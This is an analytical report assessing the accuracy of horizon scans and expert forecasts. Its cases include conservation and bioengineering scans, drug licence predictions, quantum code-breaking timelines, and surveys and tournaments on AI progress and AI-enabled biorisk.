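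The reviewers reached these verdicts by writing a short review of each topic, counting the scientific and news articles that mentioned it before and after the scan, and using Delphi-style scoring to judge how far its importance had changed (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2024, in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*). Eight of the nine reviewers had also helped write the original scan, *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010* (Sutherland, Clout and colleagues), so they were largely assessing their own work.

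The verdicts may still be right, and few people would dispute the one on microplastics. But article counts measure attention rather than harm, and they tend to rise for most topics because scientists publish more every year. The review also lacks an obvious baseline, the candidates that the panel rejected in 2009. If those grew in importance just as often, the panel's choices added nothing. Kemp and colleagues published the anonymised score sheets for their whole long list, so this comparison is possible for the 2020 scan.

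The evidence that the panel identified issues early is better. In 2010, about three quarters of the conservation organisations questioned had not heard of microplastics as an issue, and about half had not heard of synthetic meat. Kemp and colleagues estimate that the conservation scans identified both topics about six years before they attracted public attention.

People who cite the review tend to make its results sound better than they were. Sutherland and Ockendon wrote that "almost all" of the issues had increased in importance, although four of the 15 had low effects or had not emerged. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* mentions the five successes and the six moderate cases but not the other four.

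The 2009 list gave no dates, so the review cannot show whether the panel judged timing well, and the three issues that had not emerged cannot be counted as late.

### Did the bioengineering bands hold?

The timing in the two bioengineering scans can be at least partly checked. If the bands are counted from publication, the 2017 scan's under-5-year band ended in November 2022, and its 5–10-year band runs until November 2027, when its last band begins. The 2020 scan's under-5-year band ended in May 2025, and its last band begins in May 2030.

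The table covers eight of the 40 issues. The verdicts are this report's own reading, not the findings of a published review. Many of the issues are useful technologies that carry risks, so most rows concern the capability or its first use. None records large-scale harm.

| Issue | Scan and band | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome editing | 2017, under 5 years | A scientist in China announced the birth of two gene-edited girls in 2018 | On time |
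| New approaches to gene drives | 2017, under 5 years | Laboratory research continued, but nobody had released a gene drive into the wild by November 2022 | On time for research, late at best for release |
| Enhanced photosynthesis in crops | 2017, under 5 years | Engineered plants gained about 20% more biomass in the field, but no such food crop was in commercial use by November 2022 | On time for the capability, late at best for farming |
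| Vaccines and therapies made in plants | 2017, 5–10 years | Canada approved a plant-made COVID-19 vaccine in February 2022, but its maker's owner decided to close the company a year later | Early by nine months |
| Illegal drugs made with engineered organisms | 2017, 5–10 years | No publicly known production by criminals | Not yet due |
| Platform technologies for pandemics | 2017, over 10 years | Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines built on such platforms in December 2020 | Early by about seven years |
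| Designing proteins by function | 2020, under 5 years | Researchers were using AI to design working proteins by 2023 | On time for the capability |
| Replacement organs from pigs | 2020, over 10 years | Surgeons transplanted a gene-edited pig heart into a living patient in January 2022, but the procedure is still experimental | Early by about eight years for first use |

Eight hand-picked issues cannot give an accuracy rate. They are spread across the bands, but their outcomes are fairly easy to establish, so the selection may favour issues that made news. Even a count of all 40 would be lopsided, because neither over-10-year band has begun, and issues in those bands can so far only have emerged early or be not yet due.

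Still, the scan badly misjudged the timing of pandemic platforms, which are methods for developing vaccines, treatments or tests that scientists can adapt quickly to a new disease. The scan mentioned existing examples, such as standard components for influenza vaccines. By May 2020, as Kemp and colleagues noted, many of the COVID-19 vaccine candidates in testing came from platforms first used for influenza, SARS or Ebola.

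The way Wintle and colleagues sorted the issues seems to explain the long band. They put issues with potential near-term effects on critical systems such as food, health or geopolitics in the first band, and issues that influence society indirectly, through platforms, markets or infrastructure, in the last. This is a reasonable way to sort issues by how direct their effects are, but it is a poor way to estimate their timing.

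The panel could not have known when the next pandemic would start. Once it did, governments had strong reasons to pay for vaccines and make them available quickly. A conditional label, such as "important as soon as a new disease spreads widely", would have been more accurate than any of the three bands and more useful to a government deciding whether to fund the work before an outbreak.

The verdict on plant-made medicines depends on the start date and on what counts as arrival. The Canadian vaccine was early if counted from the scan's publication in November 2017, but within the 5–10 year band if counted from the workshop a year earlier. If the capability alone counts, the issue had arrived before the scan. Wintle and colleagues note that the same company, Medicago, made ten million doses of an influenza vaccine in plants within a month in 2012. Regulators approved a plant-made drug for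 Gaucher's disease, an inherited disorder, that same year.

Gene drives are harder still to judge. A gene drive is a genetic change that spreads through a wild population because offspring inherit it more often than usual. It could suppress malaria mosquitoes, for example, but could also disrupt ecosystems. The issue was in the under-5 band, but according to its description, legal use would probably remain confined to laboratories, and perhaps limited contained field trials, until society permitted more. The band was therefore wrong if read as a date for releases, which the description did not predict.

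Some issues were almost certain to fit their time band because they were already under way. Wintle and colleagues put "Accelerating defense agency research" in the under-5-year group, but they also reported that one US defence agency, DARPA, had supplied almost 60% of the country's synthetic biology funding in 2014. In 2020 Kemp and colleagues noted only that military funding "remained substantial", which shows that the issue was still relevant but not that the research had accelerated.

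Comparing the two scans with each other gives only a loose check on consistency, because half the participants were new and few issues appeared in both scans in the same form. The 2017 panel put the disruption of drug markets by new makers more than ten years away, and the 2020 panel put a similar issue, distributed drug manufacturing, at 5–10 years. Both labels fit a date between late 2027 and mid-2030. Gene drives, by contrast, moved from under 5 years to 5–10, although the 2020 panel considered them only in farming.

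### Licence dates from the companies themselves

Five-year bands are forgiving. A study of drug licensing dates shows what happens when well-informed people try to be more precise.

The horizon-scanning centre for England's National Health Service asked drug companies when they expected their products to get a European licence. *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions* (Doos, Ward and colleagues, 2016) compared the answers with the actual dates for drugs licensed from 2009 to 2013. A prediction counted as accurate if it was within a month of the actual date.

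Only 26 of the 108 predicted licence dates (24%) passed. Even among the 63 predictions that companies made within two years of the licence, only 17 (27%) were accurate. For predictions made earlier than that, the figure was 9 out of 45 (20%), and two thirds named a date that was too early. (The abstract gives 65.4% for short-term predictions, but this is the share of the accurate predictions that were short-term, not the share of short-term predictions that were accurate.)

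The companies knew their own trial results and plans, but still mostly got the month of licensing wrong. They did better at predicting when they would apply for a licence, and 44% of those predictions were accurate. This makes sense because a company has some control over when it applies, while the regulator largely determines when the licence comes. This suggests that inside knowledge helps less when somebody else makes the final decision.

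The one-month test is strict. When a new drug was licensed later than predicted, the average delay was about ten months, which would often leave it in the same five-year band. So the study suggests treating narrow dates, and issues close to the edge of a band, with caution, but it doesn't show that broad bands are usually wrong.

The real record was probably worse than these figures, because the study included only drugs that were eventually licensed. It left out any date a company predicted for a drug that then failed its trials.

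### Alerts and predictions

People who run horizon scans often reply that timing is not their main aim. Hulme's (2024) review of foresight methods for dealing with invasive species, *Trouble on the horizon*, describes their aim as better preparation rather than better prediction. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* gives a similar purpose, to reduce the chance of being suddenly confronted with major changes. Wintle and colleagues warned that their more speculative projections might not come true, and that trend analysis would probably work better for precisely defined events with past data.

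The conservation scans had a budget of £9,000 a year, according to Sutherland and Ockendon. At that price, a few false alarms are acceptable if the scans also give conservationists several extra years to study an issue like microplastics. A scan with no false alarms would probably be too cautious.

The defence is weaker for issues that the panel never raised, because the panel didn't alert anyone to them either. Hulme points out that one scan of future challenges in biological invasions anticipated neither a global pandemic nor the rise of AI. A scan may also do little to alert people to issues they already know about. On average, 69% of participants had already heard of each issue on the final 2020 list, though policymakers may have known fewer of them.

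It is also hard to show that a warning made any difference. *A horizon scan of emerging issues for global conservation in 2019* notes that the European Parliament voted in January 2018 to ban fishing with electric currents, a topic from an earlier scan. The vote may reflect existing awareness of the practice, and the practice continued much as before.

Alerts can be tested against later assessments. Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*, checked a Spanish programme that identified 338 emerging health technologies from 2016 to 2023. Of those from its main sources, 31% later received a full assessment, three years after the programme identified them. These figures give a hit rate and a warning time, but the number of assessed technologies that the programme missed would be more informative.

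The time bands still need to be at least roughly right for their intended uses. Wintle and colleagues added them because some decision-makers plan for distant futures, while others focus on "nearer term issues that require immediate attention". Hulme recommends the same three bands so that decision-makers can set priorities and reviewers can later check the results. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge presented the 2017 scan at a meeting of the states party to the Biological Weapons Convention, so its readers included people who set such priorities.

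The defence also weakens the case for the bands, because evidence that structured groups forecast well cannot support them if the groups were not forecasting. Kemp and colleagues cite early studies in which their protocol did well against prediction markets, where people bet on the outcomes of defined events. But their own participants scored issues for suitability, which rewards novelty as well as plausibility, so a high score does not mean that an issue is likely or show when it might emerge.

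Reporting standards might help a little. In *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Fairweather and colleagues (2026) drew up a checklist for health scans that includes their time horizon and the certainty of their evidence. They applied a draft to 17 past reports from their own centre and found that none had assessed certainty.

Kemp and colleagues suggested pairing future scans with systematic reviews of their accuracy. Those reviews would be much easier if each time band came with a named event and a probability. For example, replacing "Platform technologies, over 10 years" with "A 30% chance that regulators authorise a vaccine built on a reusable platform during a pandemic before November 2027" would prevent arguments about what arrived in 2020.

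## Surveys that ask for the same date year after year

Nobody can score a forecast that gives a named event a probability before the forecast period ends. But if a survey asks for the same forecast again a few years later, reviewers can see which way the answers are moving.

Suppose a panel of experts in 2010 expected a risk to arrive in 20 years, and answered the same question again in 2015 and 2020. The table shows three possible sets of answers, with the implied arrival date in brackets.

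| Survey | Date recedes | Date holds | Date moves closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 20 years (2030) | 20 years (2030) | 20 years (2030) |
| 2015 | 20 years (2035) | 15 years (2030) | 12 years (2027) |
| 2020 | 20 years (2040) | 10 years (2030) | 4 years (2024) |

If $\Delta t$ years pass between two surveys and the stated distance changes by $\Delta D$, the implied date moves by

$$\Delta T = \Delta t + \Delta D$$

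When surveys are five years apart and the label stays the same, as in the table, the forecast date moves five years later (5 + 0 = 5). If the label shortens by eight years, the date moves three years earlier (5 − 8 = −3). In that case, if the later panels were better informed, the 2010 label of 20 years was too long. A date that stays the same shows that the panel is consistent, but it could be consistently wrong.

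A forecast can be correct even if its date keeps receding. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, no matter how many years have passed without it, the chance that it will happen within the next 13.5 years is always about 50%, because 0.95 to the power 13.5 is about 0.5. A forecaster who gives "13 or 14 years" as the point of even odds, and repeats it until the event happens, will have been right every time. A constant yearly chance could describe a lucky discovery, but it is a worse description of a machine that engineers build in stages, since each year's work should bring completion nearer.

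### Code-breaking quantum computers

RSA is a widely used encryption system that is secure only as long as nobody can factor very large numbers. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor them efficiently. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) still listed RSA with a 2,048-bit key as unbroken on 1 December 2026, and gave 21 as the largest number factored with Shor's algorithm on real hardware.

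The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that studies risk for the financial sector, has published an expert survey on the threat from quantum computers almost every year since 2019. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2020*, by Mosca and Piani, dates the first edition to November 2019. The main question has stayed the same. Experts estimate how likely it is that, within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, somebody will build a quantum computer that can factor a 2,048-bit number in under 24 hours. The question is about capability, so a machine would count even if nobody ever used it in an attack.

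Experts choose from seven probability ranges, such as "under 5%" or "about 50%". The analysts average the low ends of the chosen ranges, then the high ends, so each result is also a range. The figures below come from the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2022* and Mosca and Piani's 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions of the report. Some are calculated from the published counts of answers. The last column converts each edition's answers to the same calendar year by linear interpolation between its 10- and 15-year figures.

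| Edition | Experts | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 15 years | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40 | 1–6% | 10–27% | 31–55% | 23–44% |
| 2023 | 37 | 4–11% | 17–31% | 33–54% | 23–40% |
| 2024 | 32 | 5–14% | 19–34% | 39–62% | 23–40% |
| 2025 | 26 | not in summary | 28–49% | 51–70% | 28–49% |

People usually quote the 10-year figures, which climb steeply. Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (2024) describes the upper figure of 34% as "up from 31% in 2023". But the 10-year window in the 2024 edition ends a year later than the one in the 2023 edition, so the figure should rise even if nobody changes their mind. The estimate for 2035 barely moved between the two editions. The full 2024 report also compares the editions by calendar year and finds them broadly consistent.

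Only the 2025 edition shows a clear rise in the probability for 2035, of five to nine percentage points. Even so, the implied date has stayed roughly the same since 2022. If we use the midpoint of each range, which Mosca and Piani warn is not a best estimate, the chance that the machine exists reaches 50% in about 2038, 2039, 2039 and 2038 in the four editions.

Before that, the expected date seems to have moved later. In the 2019 survey, about 23% of experts thought the machine likely by 2030, and half thought so by 2035. In 2024, only 3 of 32 (9%) gave it even odds or better within five years, and 10 of 32 (31%) within ten. *Future Quantum Computers May Pose Threat to Today's Most-Secure Communications* (2020), from the American research organisation RAND, warned that such machines could be 12 to 15 years away, or 2032–2035.

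Some experts did become more pessimistic. One said in the 2023 survey that the leading type of superconducting qubit would soon "hit a roadblock in scalability". Another had given about the same odds every year since 2019, which pushed the date back each time, and wrote, "This is intentional." That expert was treating the arrival of the quantum computer rather like an event with the same chance of happening each year.

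### Who answers the survey

The rise in 2025 could reflect real news or a change in the panel. The number of experts fell from 40 in 2022 to 26 in 2025, and in 2024 only 14 had taken part in every edition. Ivezic (2026), in a review also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, argues that with so few people and such wide ranges it is hard to tell a change of opinion from noise. The "about 50%" answer covers 30% to 70%, so an expert who believes the chance is around 30% might choose it one year and "under 30%" the next.

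Ivezic adds that the average can shift enough to make headlines if two or three people change their answers. That claim seems a little strong. When one of 26 experts moves from "under 30%" to "about 50%", the upper average rises by 40/26, or about 1.5 percentage points. Three such moves would add less than five points, but the upper 10-year figure rose by 15.

Dropouts could matter more. In 2024, 11 of the 32 experts put the 10-year chance between 1% and 5%. If six of them had declined to answer, the remaining 26 would have produced a range of 23–41% in place of 19–34%, although nobody had changed their mind. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would account for nearly half of the rise. (Ivezic makes the rise look larger than it was by giving the lower 10-year figure for 2024 as 14%. It was 19%.)

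Following the same people avoids this problem. Mosca and Piani found the estimates more consistent across editions when they counted only the regular participants, which suggests that some of the movement in the full panel's estimates comes from changes in who answered. The regulars are still volunteers, though. The organisers approach people from a list of more than a hundred leading experts. Some never reply, and others decline because they lack time or their employer forbids it.

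Volunteer bias could skew the results in either direction. People who build quantum computers may be too hopeful about their own field, while those working on secret projects may know of progress they cannot mention. Ivezic points out that nobody on the 2025 panel was based in China. The organisers also have an interest in the result, since Mosca co-founded evolutionQ, the company that runs the survey and sells products to protect against quantum attacks. The reports declare this interest and publish the counts of answers, so readers can check the averages.

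### The falling cost of the attack

Between the surveys, researchers have been revising their estimates of how large a quantum computer would have to be to carry out an attack. They usually measure size in physical qubits, which store the computer's information. Physical qubits are error-prone, so the computer has to spread each reliable "logical" qubit over many of them.

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) put the number of qubits needed at 20 million. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) reduced it to under a million with the same hardware assumptions, including an error in one operation per thousand.

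Gidney's main saving came from a change in the arithmetic, building on work by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher. Shor's algorithm multiplies numbers as long as the key, and people had assumed the computer must hold at least one number of that length. The newer method works with remainders after division by many small primes, each only about 22 bits long. It then adds the contributions from these remainders and keeps only the leading digits, because an approximate answer is enough to reveal the pattern that Shor's algorithm detects. The original version saved qubits but needed about 2 trillion of a resource-intensive basic operation, compared with 3 billion in 2019. Gidney cut the 2 trillion by more than a factor of 100.

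The smaller machine is also slower, taking most of a week compared with eight hours for the 2019 design. It would therefore miss the survey question's 24-hour limit, although an attacker who wanted a valuable key would probably be willing to wait the extra days.

Estimates from 2026 are lower again. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses a family of error-correcting codes that pack more logical qubits into the same number of physical ones. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe, 2026) assumes superconducting qubits designed so that one of the two main types of error almost never happens.

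| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time to break one key |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | under 100,000 | 1 month |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | 400,000 | 1 day |
| Londe, October 2026 | about 23,000 | 3.14 days |
| Londe, October 2026 | about 611,000 | 1.25 hours |

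The figures are not all comparable. Londe's 23,000 requires qubits that go about a century without the rarer type of error. If they go only an hour, the number roughly doubles to 45,000. The codes behind *The Pinnacle Architecture* are harder to run. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) warns that the conventional computer that finds the errors may take 30 to 100 milliseconds each time, slowing the whole computation, and recommends planning for several hundred thousand qubits. *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* (Ivezic 2026) points out that even Gidney's more conservative design assumes a chip with no defective qubits.

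Still, if the number of qubits engineers can build doubles every two years, the 20-fold reduction between 2019 and 2025 should bring the date forward by 2 × log₂ 20, or almost nine years. The survey's even-odds date moved by about one year in 2025, although experts on the panel cited Gidney's paper as a major advance.

One possible reason is that they already expected something like it. Estimates had fallen from about a billion qubits in 2010 to 20 million in 2019, halving roughly every 1.6 years. Extending that trend to 2025 gives about 1.5 million, not far from Gidney's figure. The number of qubits is also only part of the difficulty, because engineers must keep all of them accurate at once. Most of the 2026 papers appeared after the 2025 survey had closed, so the next edition will show whether they change many respondents' views.

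Other forecasters are more cautious than the panel. A model in *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to cryptocurrencies, gives about a one-in-six chance of a code-breaking machine by 2035 and about 60% by 2050.

Keeping the question fixed also has drawbacks. Much of today's encryption uses elliptic curves instead of RSA, and Londe estimates that a machine of at most 30,000 of the same qubits could break a common version of it in an hour. The ability to break widely used encryption may therefore exist some time before the event in the survey happens. The question also doesn't cover advances in code-breaking on ordinary computers, with or without AI. Rewriting the question each year would make the survey less useful for tracking opinion, but the dates that companies use for planning, often through a rule known as Mosca's inequality, apply to only one kind of key and one kind of machine.

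### Human-level AI, from 1972 to 2023

People have long asked when AI will match human abilities, but they have rarely kept the question the same. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists on when a computer would show adult human-level intelligence. The median answer was 50 years, or about 2022.

The median date of 2022 was too early, since no system that year matched an adult in every area. It was still a much better forecast than the one people tend to remember from that period, which came from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. He wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

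In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years ahead, so the receding date in the example above also appears across many forecasters. They also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like past predictions that had already failed. Many people concluded that expert opinion on the subject was worthless.

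The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, noticed that the dataset did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a spreadsheet column about how each person had arrived at a prediction, and they agreed that the finding was wrong. The cluster at 15 to 25 years does not depend on that column, but it may be partly due to selection, since somebody who thinks human-level AI is 80 years off has little reason to publish a date. Michie asked everybody on the panel and got a median of 50 years, at a time when Simon's deadline was 13 years away.

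Grace and colleagues later ran three large surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached a 50% probability.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Years away | Every occupation |
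|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for AI to do every task moved only one year earlier. It moved another 13 years earlier over the next year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Judged by the 2023 responses, the earlier labels were much too long.

The answers about occupations make this harder to interpret. Respondents expected machines to be able to do every occupation 77 years later than every task in the 2016 survey, and 69 years later in the 2023 survey. Since occupations consist of tasks, the date for occupations should be about the same or a little earlier. The wording also affects how the forecasts change between surveys. From 2016 to 2022, the date for occupations moved 26 years later, while the date for tasks hardly moved. Answers also implied later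 dates when the question gave a year and asked for the probability of success by then than when it gave a probability and asked for the year.

Differences of this size suggest that many respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out from whatever the question brought to mind. A single date from such a survey deserves little weight as a horizon label. The jump in 2023 is better evidence because it appeared under both wordings, but it shows only that opinion changed, not that the new opinion is correct.

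The overall date also depends on who responds. In 2016, researchers from Asia expected machines to manage every task in 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74. A larger share of replies from one continent could therefore shift the overall date by years. Only 15% to 21% of the people contacted took part in each survey, so the mix of respondents could easily have changed from one survey to the next.

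### The 2026 wave of LEAP

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, avoids some of these problems by going back to the same people. Its members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate predictions in past forecasting tournaments. The eighth wave, from April and May 2026, asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

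- it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks;
- it costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists forecast whether more than half of LEAP's own members would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, rather than forecasting directly when it would exist. This gives the question a clear resolution, but a future panel might be slow to agree or might read the definition differently. A footnote to the same article describes AGI as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which sounds like a stricter standard than the 90th percentile.

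The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The figure of 2050 is easy to misquote because it assumes the panel will agree this century, and there is a 20% chance that it won't. The overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%, roughly halfway between 2050 and 2065. So the date comparable to those in the researcher surveys is nearer 2057 than 2050, although combining medians this way is only approximate.

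LEAP's date is later than the 2047 given by the 2023 survey, even though its target should be easier to reach, since it leaves out physical work, ignores a tenth of the tasks and allows a cost five times the human one. This difference doesn't show that anybody has become more sceptical since 2023, because the two surveys asked different people. LEAP's economists and policy researchers may expect slower progress than people who publish machine-learning papers do.

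LEAP asked the same people twice how much impact AI will have had on society by 2040, and their answers are a better guide to the trend. The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by importance. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

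Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both in mid-2025 and nine months later, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. The same people answered about the same year, 2040, both times, so a change in the panel or the target year can't explain the rise.

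The shift was modest. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which closed half of the gap between the two groups. Both groups now expect larger effects by the same date than they did in 2025, which implies that nine months earlier they would have labelled those effects as further away. They may raise their forecasts again, because on one narrower question AI had almost reached their year-end forecasts before the survey closed.

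## Tournaments and surveys whose AI questions have been decided

Repeated surveys can show which way opinion is moving, but its accuracy can be judged only after the questions resolve. Several sets of AI forecasts made since 2022 have now resolved. Most looked only one to three years ahead, so they are a better test of short time-horizon labels than of long ones.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether people who forecast accurately over a few years share a view of distant risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the 38 of 172 questions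 that had known outcomes by mid-2025.

Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they put on the results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
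| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both are far worse than the score from forecasting 50% every time.

These scores probably exaggerate the failure. A forecaster who misjudged the general pace of progress in language models would have missed all four results, so the misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. The Olympiad question also asked for the year in which AI would first win gold, so it could be settled by 2025 only if AI won early. Without that question, the averages rise to 12% and 30%, which is still poor.

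The same forecasters, who had underestimated progress in AI, overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts did in both fields, so they were less accurate than the experts on AI and more accurate on climate.

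Perhaps for that reason, the two groups came out almost level overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individually, however, they did not beat either the no-change rule or a rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

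The no-change rule did well on the whole set but missed every AI result in the table, so its overall record is no reason to apply it to AI capabilities.

The organisers had also hoped that short-run accuracy would indicate whose views on distant risks deserve more trust. The correlations between accuracy and forecasts of various risks by 2100 were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Some of this may be noise, because 38 partly overlapping questions are a crude measure of a person's skill, which makes any real correlation look weaker. Still, on this evidence, a forecaster's recent accuracy does not support a label such as "AI catastrophe is a remote prospect". More questions fall due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

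### Forecasts for 2025 from people who expected fast progress

The AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked for forecasts about a year ahead, to the end of 2025, and analysed the answers with Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The 421 respondents came mostly through social media and the AI Digest's newsletter, and were much more bullish than the tournament's participants. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

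| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
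| OpenAI raises its cyber risk rating to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its rating for model autonomy to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risk to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

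(Respondents also gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion, but the company dropped that category.)

Epoch AI judged the benchmark forecasts to be mostly right, which is fair for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. For OSWorld, that judgment relied on a result of 66.3%, which Epoch AI later corrected to 72.6%, making the forecast 13 points too low instead of six. The forecast for hacking tasks was 20 points too low. Some respondents seem to have based their forecasts on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend, and many thought developers would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

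The largest error was on the question about money. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. This explains only part of the shortfall. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, still well below the actual $30.4 billion.

The risk ratings are harder to interpret because OpenAI sets them itself. Its framework allowed a high rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risk if a model gave anyone with basic training "meaningfully improved assistance" towards creating a threat. OpenAI's judgement of a model's capability therefore decided the question, even if nobody had tried to make anything dangerous.

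Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others. Those who gave later dates were slightly more accurate, though the difference could be due to chance. As in the tournament, people with quite different long-run labels made good short-run forecasts.

### A written test and a laboratory trial

OpenAI's biological rating concerned how much a model could help people in a laboratory. Researchers call this uplift, the increase in a person's success at a task when they have access to an AI system. Two studies of biological risk collected forecasts about AI and then compared them with results, one using a score on a written test and the other using the performance of novices at a laboratory bench.

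The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters about the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. They estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median respondent expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

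The median expert also put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Once o3 had met that condition, anyone who accepted these forecasts should have raised the estimate for 2028 about fivefold.

A later survey suggests that forecasters did not raise their estimates. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists some months after o3's result. Their median for a very similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The earlier survey had a different mix of respondents, and opinions in the later one varied enormously, with a quarter of forecasters at 0.005% or below and a quarter at 1% or above. Some may not have known about o3's score. Others may have expected safeguards to offset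 it, as the first group had thought possible. It is also possible that people's estimates for a hypothetical future are a poor guide to what they will believe when it arrives, which would be a serious weakness in conditional labels based on expert opinion.

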